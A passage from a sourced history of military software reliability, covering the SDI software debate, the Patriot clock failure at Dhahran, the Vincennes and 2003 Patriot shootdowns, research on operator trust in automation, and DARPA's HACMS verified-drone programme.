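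The software would have to recognise missiles and decoys whose characteristics nobody on the American side knew. Programmers build assumptions about targets into a tracking program, for instance when they decide what to discard as noise, but the Soviet Union could change its decoys on the day of the attack. It could also jam or destroy parts of the defence, so the programmers would not know which computers and links would still work.

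SDI's software could not be tested realistically, because that would have needed something like a full Soviet missile attack. By contrast, after even a minor change, the software of a military aircraft is tested on the ground and then in flights that come close to combat conditions, and errors still appear in combat. The Air Force had also been able to test SAGE by flying real bombers against it.

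Military programmers often finish their work after delivery. The Navy flew them out to ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls. But Parnas expected an SDI war to last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for anyone to find and correct an error.

Designers can sometimes make software fail gradually, so that an error reduces performance but the system keeps working. Parnas had seen this succeed only when past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent, the computers had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack, which could disable many parts of the system at once, just when the load was greatest.

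Parnas did not expect mathematical proof to help. The proofs he had seen covered programs of under 500 lines, and people discussing SDI spoke of 10 million. Specialists in the 1980s managed two to six lines a day each, so 200 of them, probably more than existed, would have needed 36 to 109 years. His more basic objection was that nobody could write a trustworthy specification of how to defeat unknown decoys, so a proof would show only that the program matched somebody's guess. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected in a draft called *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but this did not answer Parnas's stronger objection, which was about validating the specification.

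### The Eastport panel's reply

In *Summer Study 1985*, published that December, the remaining members of the Eastport Study Group thanked Parnas and accepted much of what he had said. They agreed that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the whole system short of a war, and that no breakthrough would produce 10 million lines of error-free code. They also rejected the contractors' designs. The contractors had started with the sensors and weapons and treated the software as a late addition that would account for less than 5% of the cost.

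The panel proposed changing the system to make its software manageable. The contractors' designs depended on close coordination across the whole battle, but the panel preferred small battle groups of satellites, each able to track and shoot at whatever it could see. Separate weapons would sometimes fire at the same missile, but in preliminary simulations of the first minutes of flight, the panel's design needed only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. It would also confine an error to one group and let engineers test each group by itself.

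The panel pointed out that the United States already trusted its nuclear missiles on this basis, without having fired them all. If 16 out of 20 missiles hit their targets in tests, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

This reasoning depends on failures being independent, as do von Neumann's voting circuits and the safety devices in nuclear weapons. Suppose each battle group stops 80% of the targets in its tests. If the groups fail for unrelated reasons, the whole defence should also stop about 80%. But if they all rely on the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, they could all fail at once, and further tests against American-made decoys would not reveal the problem. The panel recommended that different suppliers write different programs. This would help with ordinary coding errors, although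 the panel also wanted research on whether separate teams tend to make the same mistakes. It would help less with decoys, because every supplier would rely on the same intelligence about the Soviet Union.

Some tasks also could not be divided among the groups. To stop too many warheads from converging on one area, the system would have to predict where all of them were going and set priorities. The panel thought this coordination valuable, but acknowledged that engineers could not easily test it directly and would have to rely on simulations.

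Parnas and the panel also judged the system against different requirements. Parnas took literally Reagan's goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete, which would require stopping nearly all of them. The panel expected early versions only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, which even a leaky defence might do. Parnas's argument is convincing against Reagan's requirement, and the panel made a reasonable case that engineers could meet the weaker one. The panel's redesign deals well with his worries about size and complexity, but it hardly addresses the problem of preparing for an attack whose characteristics are unknown.

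The SDI office circulated the report in February 1986, highlighting its conclusion that the technology needed for the software could be developed within several years. Parnas had complained that the office was too committed to SDI to judge the research, and that every panel member stood to profit if the programme continued. His complaint is a good reason to check the panel's reasoning carefully, though its members were blunt about the contractors' work. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was more pessimistic. In May 1988 it found a significant probability that the software would cause a catastrophic failure, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputed the finding. No attack ever settled the question, because SDI turned into other missile defence programmes under later presidents (Cimbala 2014).

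### Why physicists had more authority

Slayton's *Arguments that Count*, a history of missile defence from 1949 to 2012, compares the physicists who advised on it with the computing experts. Neither group was unanimous, but her article *Speaking as scientists* finds that physicists reached some consensus by appealing to natural laws, while computing professionals remained divided between theory and practice.

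The Eastport report contains both kinds of argument. A weapon in orbit with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5% of the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5% of evenly spread weapons could reach them in the first minutes. Anyone can check this by dividing the area of a circle by the area of the globe, and better engineering would change the answer only by increasing the range. On software, the Eastport Study Group admitted that no law or formula could predict whether a large project would succeed. It feared that managers would choose complicated software to save money on satellites, because only the savings came with "hard" dollar figures.

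In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton argues that computing experts made up for this by appealing to common sense. Parnas's helicopters and trucks are an example, since a reader needs no mathematics to see that nobody could do the same during a nuclear attack. But a sponsor can set aside an argument from experience more easily than one from geometry, because other experienced people may disagree.

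Slayton traces the difficulty to what the software engineer Fred Brooks called "arbitrary complexity". Radar signals obey the same physics everywhere, but missile defence software also has to fit the equipment, procedures and alliances that people happen to have chosen and later change.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile battery was protecting the air base there, but it did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, traced the failure to the way Patriot's computer calculated time.

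The Army had designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 (1,500 miles an hour) in Europe. It expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the batteries faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5 and generally stayed in fixed positions.

When Patriot's radar detected a possible missile, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed signals only from an area around that point, called the *range gate*. If it found the object there, it confirmed the object as a Scud and kept tracking it. An error in the time therefore moved the gate, and a large enough error moved it off the missile.

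The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third. The digits run 0.0001100110011… without end, and Patriot's 24-bit registers had to cut them off. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a University of Toronto web page, puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095. The calculated time fell behind by that fraction of a second at every tick:

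100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that a slightly slow clock should not have mattered, because tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses. If the program calculates both times the same way, almost all of the error cancels, and an interval of one second is wrong by only about a millionth of a second. But when programmers adapted Patriot to fast missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion and did not insert it everywhere it was needed. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second in the result.

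| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The errors and distances come from GAO. The last column extrapolates from Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Patriot officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's distances imply a missile moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At Mach 5 the shift would be closer to 575 metres, still far too much. Against a Mach 2 aircraft after four hours, the same flaw would have moved the gate only about 9 metres.

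The Army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders had decided against it because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software but did not work out how long a battery could run before it stopped tracking. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting a battery would have reset its clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

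An ordinary programming mistake contributed to the failure, and a careful check of every time conversion in the program might have found it. But the program could still track Scuds for the few hours that its designers had expected a battery to run, so it would have passed a test of that length. The Army had changed how it used Patriot without changing what it tested for, and it ran an endurance test only after the attack. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that the Pentagon's software testing was often flawed, for instance because it relied on inaccurate models.

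Dhahran also shows the weakness in the Eastport panel's reasoning about independence. Each Patriot battery had its own radar, computer and launchers, much like the panel's battle groups. But every battery running the same software would have lost the ability to track Scuds after the same 20 hours, and short tests of each one would not have revealed the fault.

Patriot had intercepted six targets on the test range, but Iraq's Scuds, unlike those targets, broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere and flew in corkscrews. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* names this as a major reason Patriot missed at least 28 of 29 attempts, a figure based on George Lewis and Theodore Postol's analysis of video recordings. The Army's project manager claimed 70% success against Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two main documents behind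 that claim did not support it.

Missile defences did get better. Noahpinion's *Why so many of us were wrong about missile defense* argues that critics relied too heavily on experts such as Postol. According to the Army, a newer version of Patriot stopped all nine missiles that were heading for defended sites during the 2003 Iraq war, although Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. The Army had twelve years to apply what it had learned in 1991, but SDI's programmers would have had no such opportunity after a nuclear attack.

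## Operators and automation: measuring trust and workload

Soldiers were at the consoles of the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and part of their job was to prevent such mistakes. Researchers have long asked whether people can do that job. The question belongs to *human-machine teaming*, a term for both the division of work between people and automated systems and the study of how well that division works. Military sponsors have paid for research in this field since the Second World War, often to learn how much work a crew could handle and how fast.

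### What people do better

In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts, Frick and colleagues planned research for a board that served the Air Force, the Navy and the civil aviation authority. They began by asking which parts of air traffic control should go to people and which to machines.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
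| detecting faint sights and sounds | responding quickly |
| recognising patterns | applying power smoothly |
| improvising | repeating routine tasks |
| recalling relevant experience from long ago | holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| reasoning from examples to a new principle | deducing results from fixed rules |
| exercising judgement | doing several things at once |

The warning that came with this famous list is more relevant to Patriot than the list itself. A controller can take over from a failed machine only if he already knows where the aircraft are, but people who watch a machine that rarely fails become bored and inattentive. Fitts and his colleagues called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping somebody alert. They cited Norman Mackworth's tests for the Royal Air Force, in which volunteers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps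 and missed more of them after the first half hour. The psychologists therefore proposed that machines monitor people instead, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected disagreement about this and wrote that experiments could settle it.

### RAND's air-defence crews

In 1951 RAND set up a laboratory to study crews at work. Its staff built a copy of the air-defence centre at Tacoma, Washington, with mock radar screens, and used IBM machines to compute the air traffic in advance. Marzocco's internal history, *The Story of SDD* (1956), records that 28 college students manned the centre in the first run, from February to June 1952. Air Force crews took part in three more runs in 1953 and 1954.

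The staff gave each crew steadily harder problems and told it how well it had done. Because the crew's actions hardly affected the incoming traffic, the staff could prepare the traffic in advance and work out each duel between fighter and bomber by hand. Chapman (1957), in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory*, reports that the crews learned to handle several times their original load by separating important information from unimportant and taking shortcuts in their procedures. Chapman credits practice, realistic conditions and knowledge of results, but gives no separate figure for the effect of each.

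The Air Force acted quickly on these findings. In August 1953 it gave RAND $1.2 million to try the training in southern California, and within a year the Air Defense Command wanted it at 152 sites. The equipment that put simulated aircraft on real radar screens failed its first field test in 1954 and passed a second in 1955. RAND's training group also took over much of the programming for SAGE and grew into the System Development Corporation, which later built Blacker. Marzocco noted that SAGE's automation increased both the number of people air defence needed and the skill each person required.

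The main result was a measure of workload. Ignoring unimportant information helps a crew handle more traffic, but it could also lead the crew to ignore the one report that contradicts what it believes. The Army later tested air-defence crews for six days to find the load at which they should hand over to automatic operation. A computer timed every switch they pressed and counted wrong sequences. The crews took an average of 3.47 minutes to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a weapon to it. Finding out when a crew should take over from the machine needed a different experiment.

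### Symbiosis and the ten levels

J.C.R. Licklider was a psychologist before he ran ARPA's computing office. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he argued that the best arrangement was a close partnership in which people set goals and judged results while computers did the routine work between decisions. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding data and plotting graphs. He admitted that one person was a poor sample. He also said that the Air Force's research office had paid for much of the background work.

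Licklider also assigned people to handle very improbable events, because a computer would have no routine for them. He pointed out that such events can add up to a large total probability. This division of work fits Fitts's view of human flexibility, but it also gives people the cases they have practiced least.

A later project, on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, produced a scale for describing how much a computer does by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, worked at MIT with money from the Office of Naval Research. Their ten levels, in simplified form, are:

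| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, and the computer at most carries out the decision |
| 2 | The computer lists options |
| 3 | The computer suggests an option |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person stops it, and gives warning in time to do so |
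| 7 | The computer acts and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports if its program calls for a report |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to act at all |

Whether a system operates at level 6 depends on how long its operators need to intervene. If the system gives 30 seconds' warning, a crew that can recognise an error and press the stop button in 20 seconds is working at level 6. A crew that needs 40 seconds is in practice at level 7, even though it has the same button and written procedure. The scale describes who has permission to act, but only a test with real operators can show whether they have time to do so.

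### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft by radar and directs missiles at them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

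The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also served Iranian fighters. When it crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". This was a default label, so the aircraft remained a suspect until somebody showed it was harmless.

Another operator checked the aircraft's transponder, a radio device that answers queries with a code. His equipment accepted answers from only one distance at a time, and he had to adjust that distance by hand as the aircraft moved. He left it set near the airfield for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up the answer of a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14 fighter, and a colleague added "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the ship's large screens.

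Those screens showed position, course and speed but could not show altitude as it changed, so officers had to read it from numbers on their own consoles. In the last minute a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the tapes show that it climbed the whole time.

| | Ship's report afterwards | Aegis data at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | military code linked to F-14s | civilian code only |
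| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

Navy medical specialists thought that the petty officer, convinced he was seeing an attack, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The senior air-defence officer had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the false report without checking. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

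About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, while also fighting Iranian gunboats with a jammed gun. His final decision took less than a minute. One officer stood up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, which was not in the gun battle, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat.

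The investigation's head, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft much as they treated an F-14. This is a reasonable defence of Rogers, but it also shows how much depended on the default label. Correct altitude readings would have helped only if the crew could have used them to remove the label in time.

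The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays. Fogarty also recommended exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, so that crews could practise holding fire. The Office of Naval Research then spent about nine years testing training and decision aids for crews under stress. One experimental display listed the evidence against an identification beside the evidence for it, which directly addressed the petty officer's mistake.

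### Patriot in 2003

On the Vincennes, people misreported correct data. In the Patriot shootdowns, the software made the first mistake.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rules covered such missiles worldwide and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder did not answer, and the rules of engagement allowed the soldiers to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and had taught them little about identifying false alarms.

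On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that the software had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Army had told crews to keep their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, but a commander now told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without an order from the commander.

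The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense against the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Given these numbers, trust in even a very accurate machine could be misplaced. If each sortie had passed one battery and the software had mistaken one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would have classified 99.99% of the aircraft correctly but still produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Crews that accepted every alarm would have been wrong in nearly a third of their engagements. Operators needed to know how often an alarm was right, which the software's overall accuracy did not measure.

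The Army psychologist John Hawley studied the shootdowns and summed up his conclusions in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed designers for automating whatever they could without working out what job this left for the operators, and the Army for then training those operators mainly in routine drills. He argued that supervising automation takes more expertise than people usually assume, because a supervisor has to understand the situation well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. If the crew lacks that expertise, the system is fully automatic in practice, whatever its settings. A general had complained of the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", but by Hawley's account much of the responsibility lay with the Army, which had taught them that trust.

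### Dogfights and the pilot's gaze

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, made trust an explicit research goal. DARPA wanted pilots to leave close-range manoeuvring to software while they managed the wider battle.

In August 2020, programs from eight teams fought simulated dogfights. The winner, from Heron Systems, a small company, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulation gave the programs exact information about the opponent's position, which real sensors would not provide. Heron's program also favoured head-on gun attacks that pilots' training rules forbid as too dangerous.

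To measure trust, researchers at the University of Iowa fitted small training jets with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical responses and where the pilot was looking. The pilot had a battle-management task during the manoeuvres. Dan Javorsek, who then ran the programme, said in 2021 that the team compared the time the pilot spent on this task with the time spent looking outside to check on the autonomous system.

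Treating looks outside as a sign of distrust is a sensible way to measure whether a pilot is willing to rely on the software, but it gives little evidence of whether the pilot is right to do so. Looking outside is also how a pilot would notice a bad manoeuvre. To find out whether trust is justified, researchers would have to make the software fail sometimes and see whether the pilot looks up in time.

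Machine-learning programs first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control but never had to during the dogfights. This is strong evidence that the software could fly safely in those tests, but it is no evidence of how well the safety pilots would have caught a mistake. In its announcement, DARPA did not name the winner or report a result for trust.

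A successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, extends the work to several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. At that distance, pilots cannot check the software by eye and may depend on the same sensors as the software. The Air Force is also developing uncrewed aircraft to accompany its fighters, and flew two prototypes in 2025. A pilot who supervises several of them will have less time to check each one.

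### Catching a wrong machine

Military sponsors sometimes paid to find out whether people notice a machine's errors. The clearest example is an experiment that Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published in 1993, with support from the Navy and NASA. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the faults.

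Together with Mackworth's clock test and the Navy's research after the Vincennes, this is an exception to the pattern. It also supports Fitts's warning, at least for people with other work to do. The neglect was greater in how the services trained crews and tested the systems they used. Fogarty had to recommend adding airliners to missile exercises, and the Tornado inquiry found that Patriot crews had too little practice with false alarms.

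*Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies committee report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, set out 57 research objectives, including better ways to measure how people and AI perform together. DARPA's explainable AI programme had by then worked on part of this problem. Pentagon policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but set no figure for how often that judgement must succeed.

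Such a figure is possible in principle. A contract could require a test like the AGREE tests of equipment reliability, in which a crew working at full load had to hold fire on at least 95% of false missile tracks. A crew just below that standard would have about a 10% chance of handling 45 false tracks in a row correctly, so 45 straight successes would be good evidence that a crew met it. The test would also need to include real missiles, because otherwise a crew that never fired would pass.

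Forty-five false tracks in a week would make any crew suspicious, and Parasuraman's volunteers were much better at catching errors when they had reason to doubt the machine. But a Patriot crew might see its first false track after months of correct ones. A realistic test would have to hide a few errors in a very long period of normal operation. Workload takes much less time to measure, since every hour of an exercise produces data on it.

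## HACMS: proofs against hacking for military drones

In 2012 DARPA started High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to build software for drones, helicopters and cars that remote attackers could not take over. The Orange Book's top rating had required a proof that a computer's design kept secrets. For HACMS, DARPA was mainly concerned with who controlled a vehicle, and it wanted proofs about the code that ran on it.

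By then, vehicles had become networks of computers. In 2010 and 2011, the researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that an intruder who reached one computer in an ordinary car could replace the software on all of them, including those controlling the brakes. They found four ways to do this without touching the car. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who all managed HACMS for DARPA, cite this research in *The HACMS program* to illustrate the danger.

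### What had changed since the 1980s

Tools for finding proofs had become much faster. Many questions about a program can be turned into a very long formula, and a solver searches for values that make the formula true. On the same 2011 computer, the best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 competition problems, and the best solver of 2011 needed 40. Researchers could also use existing, mature tools, whereas teams in the 1980s often had to build their own.

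Fisher and her colleagues say that two finished products were crucial to DARPA's decision. Neither came from a US defence programme. One was CompCert, the French compiler with a proof, which had taken three person-years. The other was seL4, a *microkernel* from the Australian research organisation NICTA. A microkernel contains only the parts of an operating system that must run with full privileges.

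The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of C, 11 proving them correct, and nine more on methods and tools. At 230 working days a year, the 11 person-years of proof work come to about four lines per person per day, no faster than specialists had managed with Gypsy. But the result was much more useful, because the team had proved the code of a complete kernel that was also fast. It could pass a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel without a proof.

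The seL4 proof existed before HACMS, so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon influenced what researchers verified. DARPA influenced the later work by paying for the kernel's use in aircraft and choosing remote hacking as the threat to defend against.

### Sealing off the camera

HACMS worked with pairs of vehicles. Its aircraft team used a hobby quadcopter, which all the researchers could study, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The team included Boeing, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois and the seL4 developers.

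Each aircraft had two computers. A flight computer kept it in the air, and a mission computer talked to the ground station and ran extras such as a camera. The camera software ran on Linux, an ordinary operating system too large to verify, and the team assumed that attackers would break into it. They divided the mission computer's software into components and drew up a plan of which components could communicate. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 developers, explains how the plan protects the flight computer:

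1. Only one component, which handles encryption, holds the secret keys and has a connection to the flight computer.
2. seL4 allows data to pass only along the connections in the plan.
3. A message from the camera or the radio can therefore reach the flight computer only through the encryption component.
4. If that component forwards only commands that carry valid authentication, no forged command gets through.

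This argument does not depend on the camera software or on Linux. The security kernels of the 1970s were based on the same idea, but seL4 came with a finished proof about its code.

In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe the rest of the method. For each component, engineers wrote a contract stating what it assumed about its inputs and what it guaranteed about its outputs. A tool then checked whether the contracts together implied the desired property of the whole aircraft, and produced a counterexample if they did not. On the Little Bird, engineers used the tool to check that the helicopter would ignore a ground station that lacked the right level of control. Another tool used the checked plan to generate the code connecting the components, so programmers could not depart from the plan by mistake, as Autodin II's programmers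 had.

Galois designed a programming language, Ivory, that rules out many common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The team used it to rewrite the quadcopter's flight software and the critical parts of the Little Bird's.

Boeing's engineers converted the Little Bird in stages. They first ran the old mission software unchanged inside a single sealed compartment on top of seL4, which added no security. They then split it into several compartments and replaced the important ones with new code, leaving the camera on Linux. The flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system because its hardware required it. The team accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

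| Property | Evidence | Assumptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 follows its specification and keeps components apart | Code proof, extended to the machine instructions on one type of processor | The hardware is correct; the proof omits leaks through timing |
| The rewritten software has no memory errors | A programming language that excludes them | The software may still fly the aircraft badly |
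| The aircraft ignores forged or malformed commands, and eventually acts on genuine ones that reach it | Proofs about the system's design, combined with the properties above | Nobody has stolen or guessed the keys; jamming can stop commands from arriving |
| The aircraft stays inside a set area (added in the last phase) | Proof that the monitoring software meets its specification | Somebody has set the right boundary |

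### Six weeks with the source code

DARPA hired professional penetration testers as a red team and gave them the source code and all the design documents. The team could not tamper with the hardware, because DARPA was most worried about remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once.

| Stage | What the red team could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Six weeks with both aircraft | Took over the quadcopter in flight; compromised the Little Bird within an hour |
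| Phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks of remote attacks | Found no way in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | Six weeks of remote attacks, plus full control of the Linux compartment | Found no way in, and no way out of the compartment |
| Phase 3, Little Bird in flight | Hostile software in the camera and on a maintenance device | Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter flew its course |

In one phase 2 test, the red team attacked the quadcopter in flight from inside its Linux compartment. The team destroyed the camera application, but this did not affect the flight. In its final report, the team called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack" to a degree rarely seen even in fielded systems. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components.

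The HACMS tests are less open than most security tests to the objection Roger Schell would have made, that a failed attack proves little. The red team had easily beaten the original software, so its later failures were not simply due to a lack of skill. There was also a proof covering every attack that fit its assumptions, and the red team was looking for attacks outside those assumptions. Six weeks is still a short time compared with what a hostile government could spend on an aircraft it expected to fight.

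### "Someone cannot hack it"

DARPA has described these results more boldly than the researchers have. Its online case study, *HACMS*, says that the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in its compartment, and that nobody has hacked the system since, including in a public challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* goes further and says that proving software does what it should, and nothing else, "implies someone cannot hack it".

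The seL4 developers wrote that their tools "do not yet provide an overall proof of system security". They had proved theorems about the kernel and some of the code that connects components. The argument from those theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal, like the four steps above. Their proof about the program that sets up the components at start-up applied to a model of that program, not its code. Cofer and colleagues add that most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof.

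DARPA also says that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods". This is true in a broad sense, but for much of that code the evidence was that it was written in Ivory, which prevents memory errors but does not show that a program does what it should. The guarantee about the compartment is much better supported because it rests on the seL4 proof, but it holds only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Fisher and her colleagues, writing as DARPA managers, warned that the results of formal methods apply only when their assumptions are satisfied and may be weaker than a user needs.

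### Every authorised command counts as legitimate

None of the proofs concerned whether the aircraft was doing the right thing. Cofer and colleagues state as their first assumption that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance "what a legitimate user may choose to do with a military UAV". They write that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker steals a user's identity.

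A HACMS drone therefore satisfies every theorem in the programme even if its operator sends it to bomb the wrong building or acts on a misleading picture. An intruder who controls the camera cannot steer the aircraft, but can feed it false images. The mission software checks the data it receives from the camera, but the isolation proof does not establish that the images are true. The coded locks on nuclear weapons likewise could not ensure that an authorised order was right or based on true information.

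Defenders of the programme can reply that security has to come first, because any rule about targets or airspace will be implemented in software, and an intruder who can rewrite the software can delete the rule. DARPA similarly lists as a benefit of seL4 that engineers can guarantee nobody has tampered with the code that monitors a system. One working example is the boundary monitor, which overrides the rest of the software if an attack or an ordinary bug makes the aircraft start to leave its permitted area. seL4 protects the monitor from interference.

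The reply is correct, and it is a good reason to fund security early. But a protected monitor is useful only if it enforces a good rule. A boundary is easy to specify because it is a set of coordinates, and the programme produced no comparable rule for choosing targets. Security also makes an operator's orders more likely to succeed, whether they are good or bad.

### From one helicopter to the services

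Fisher and her colleagues hoped that military agencies would start to require proofs in their contracts, and that companies would then reuse the skills in civilian products such as pacemakers. DARPA funded programmes to make the methods easier to use. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) produced tools for building resistance to attack into a system's design. V-SPELLS is for modernising large, old software systems, which make up much of what the military runs. PROVERS, a 42-month programme, aims to let ordinary software engineers produce and maintain proofs as part of their normal work.

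PROVERS is a response to the difficulty of maintaining proofs. A proof can stop applying when somebody changes the code, and few people know how to repair one. In *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, a talk about his company's part in PROVERS, Cofer (2024) said that defence contractors struggle to recruit such people and that the tools are fragile and hard to fit into existing processes. His team planned to try its tools on the mission computer of a tube-launched Army drone that can carry weapons.

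Adoption was slow. In February 2025, *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that the agency was pressing for wider military use of its tools. That September, an Army article, *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), called the successes of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Two of its three writers worked at DARPA and the third advised its director's office, so they had every reason to mention fielded systems if there were any. They reported a test on a light Army vehicle and said the Army was considering a project covering a whole line of purchases instead of a single vehicle. They also cited a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, without showing how it was calculated.

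The programme of the seL4 Summit (2026), an annual conference, shows a little more progress. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described real deployments after ten years of work with the kernel. The American military projects were mostly at an earlier stage:

- The Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT had built satellite software on seL4, and a contractor was developing a way to move older programs onto it gradually.
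- A company working on Army ground robots had proofs of concept and still had to finish integrating the software.
- Another planned to demonstrate a modified version of a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police can throw into a building.

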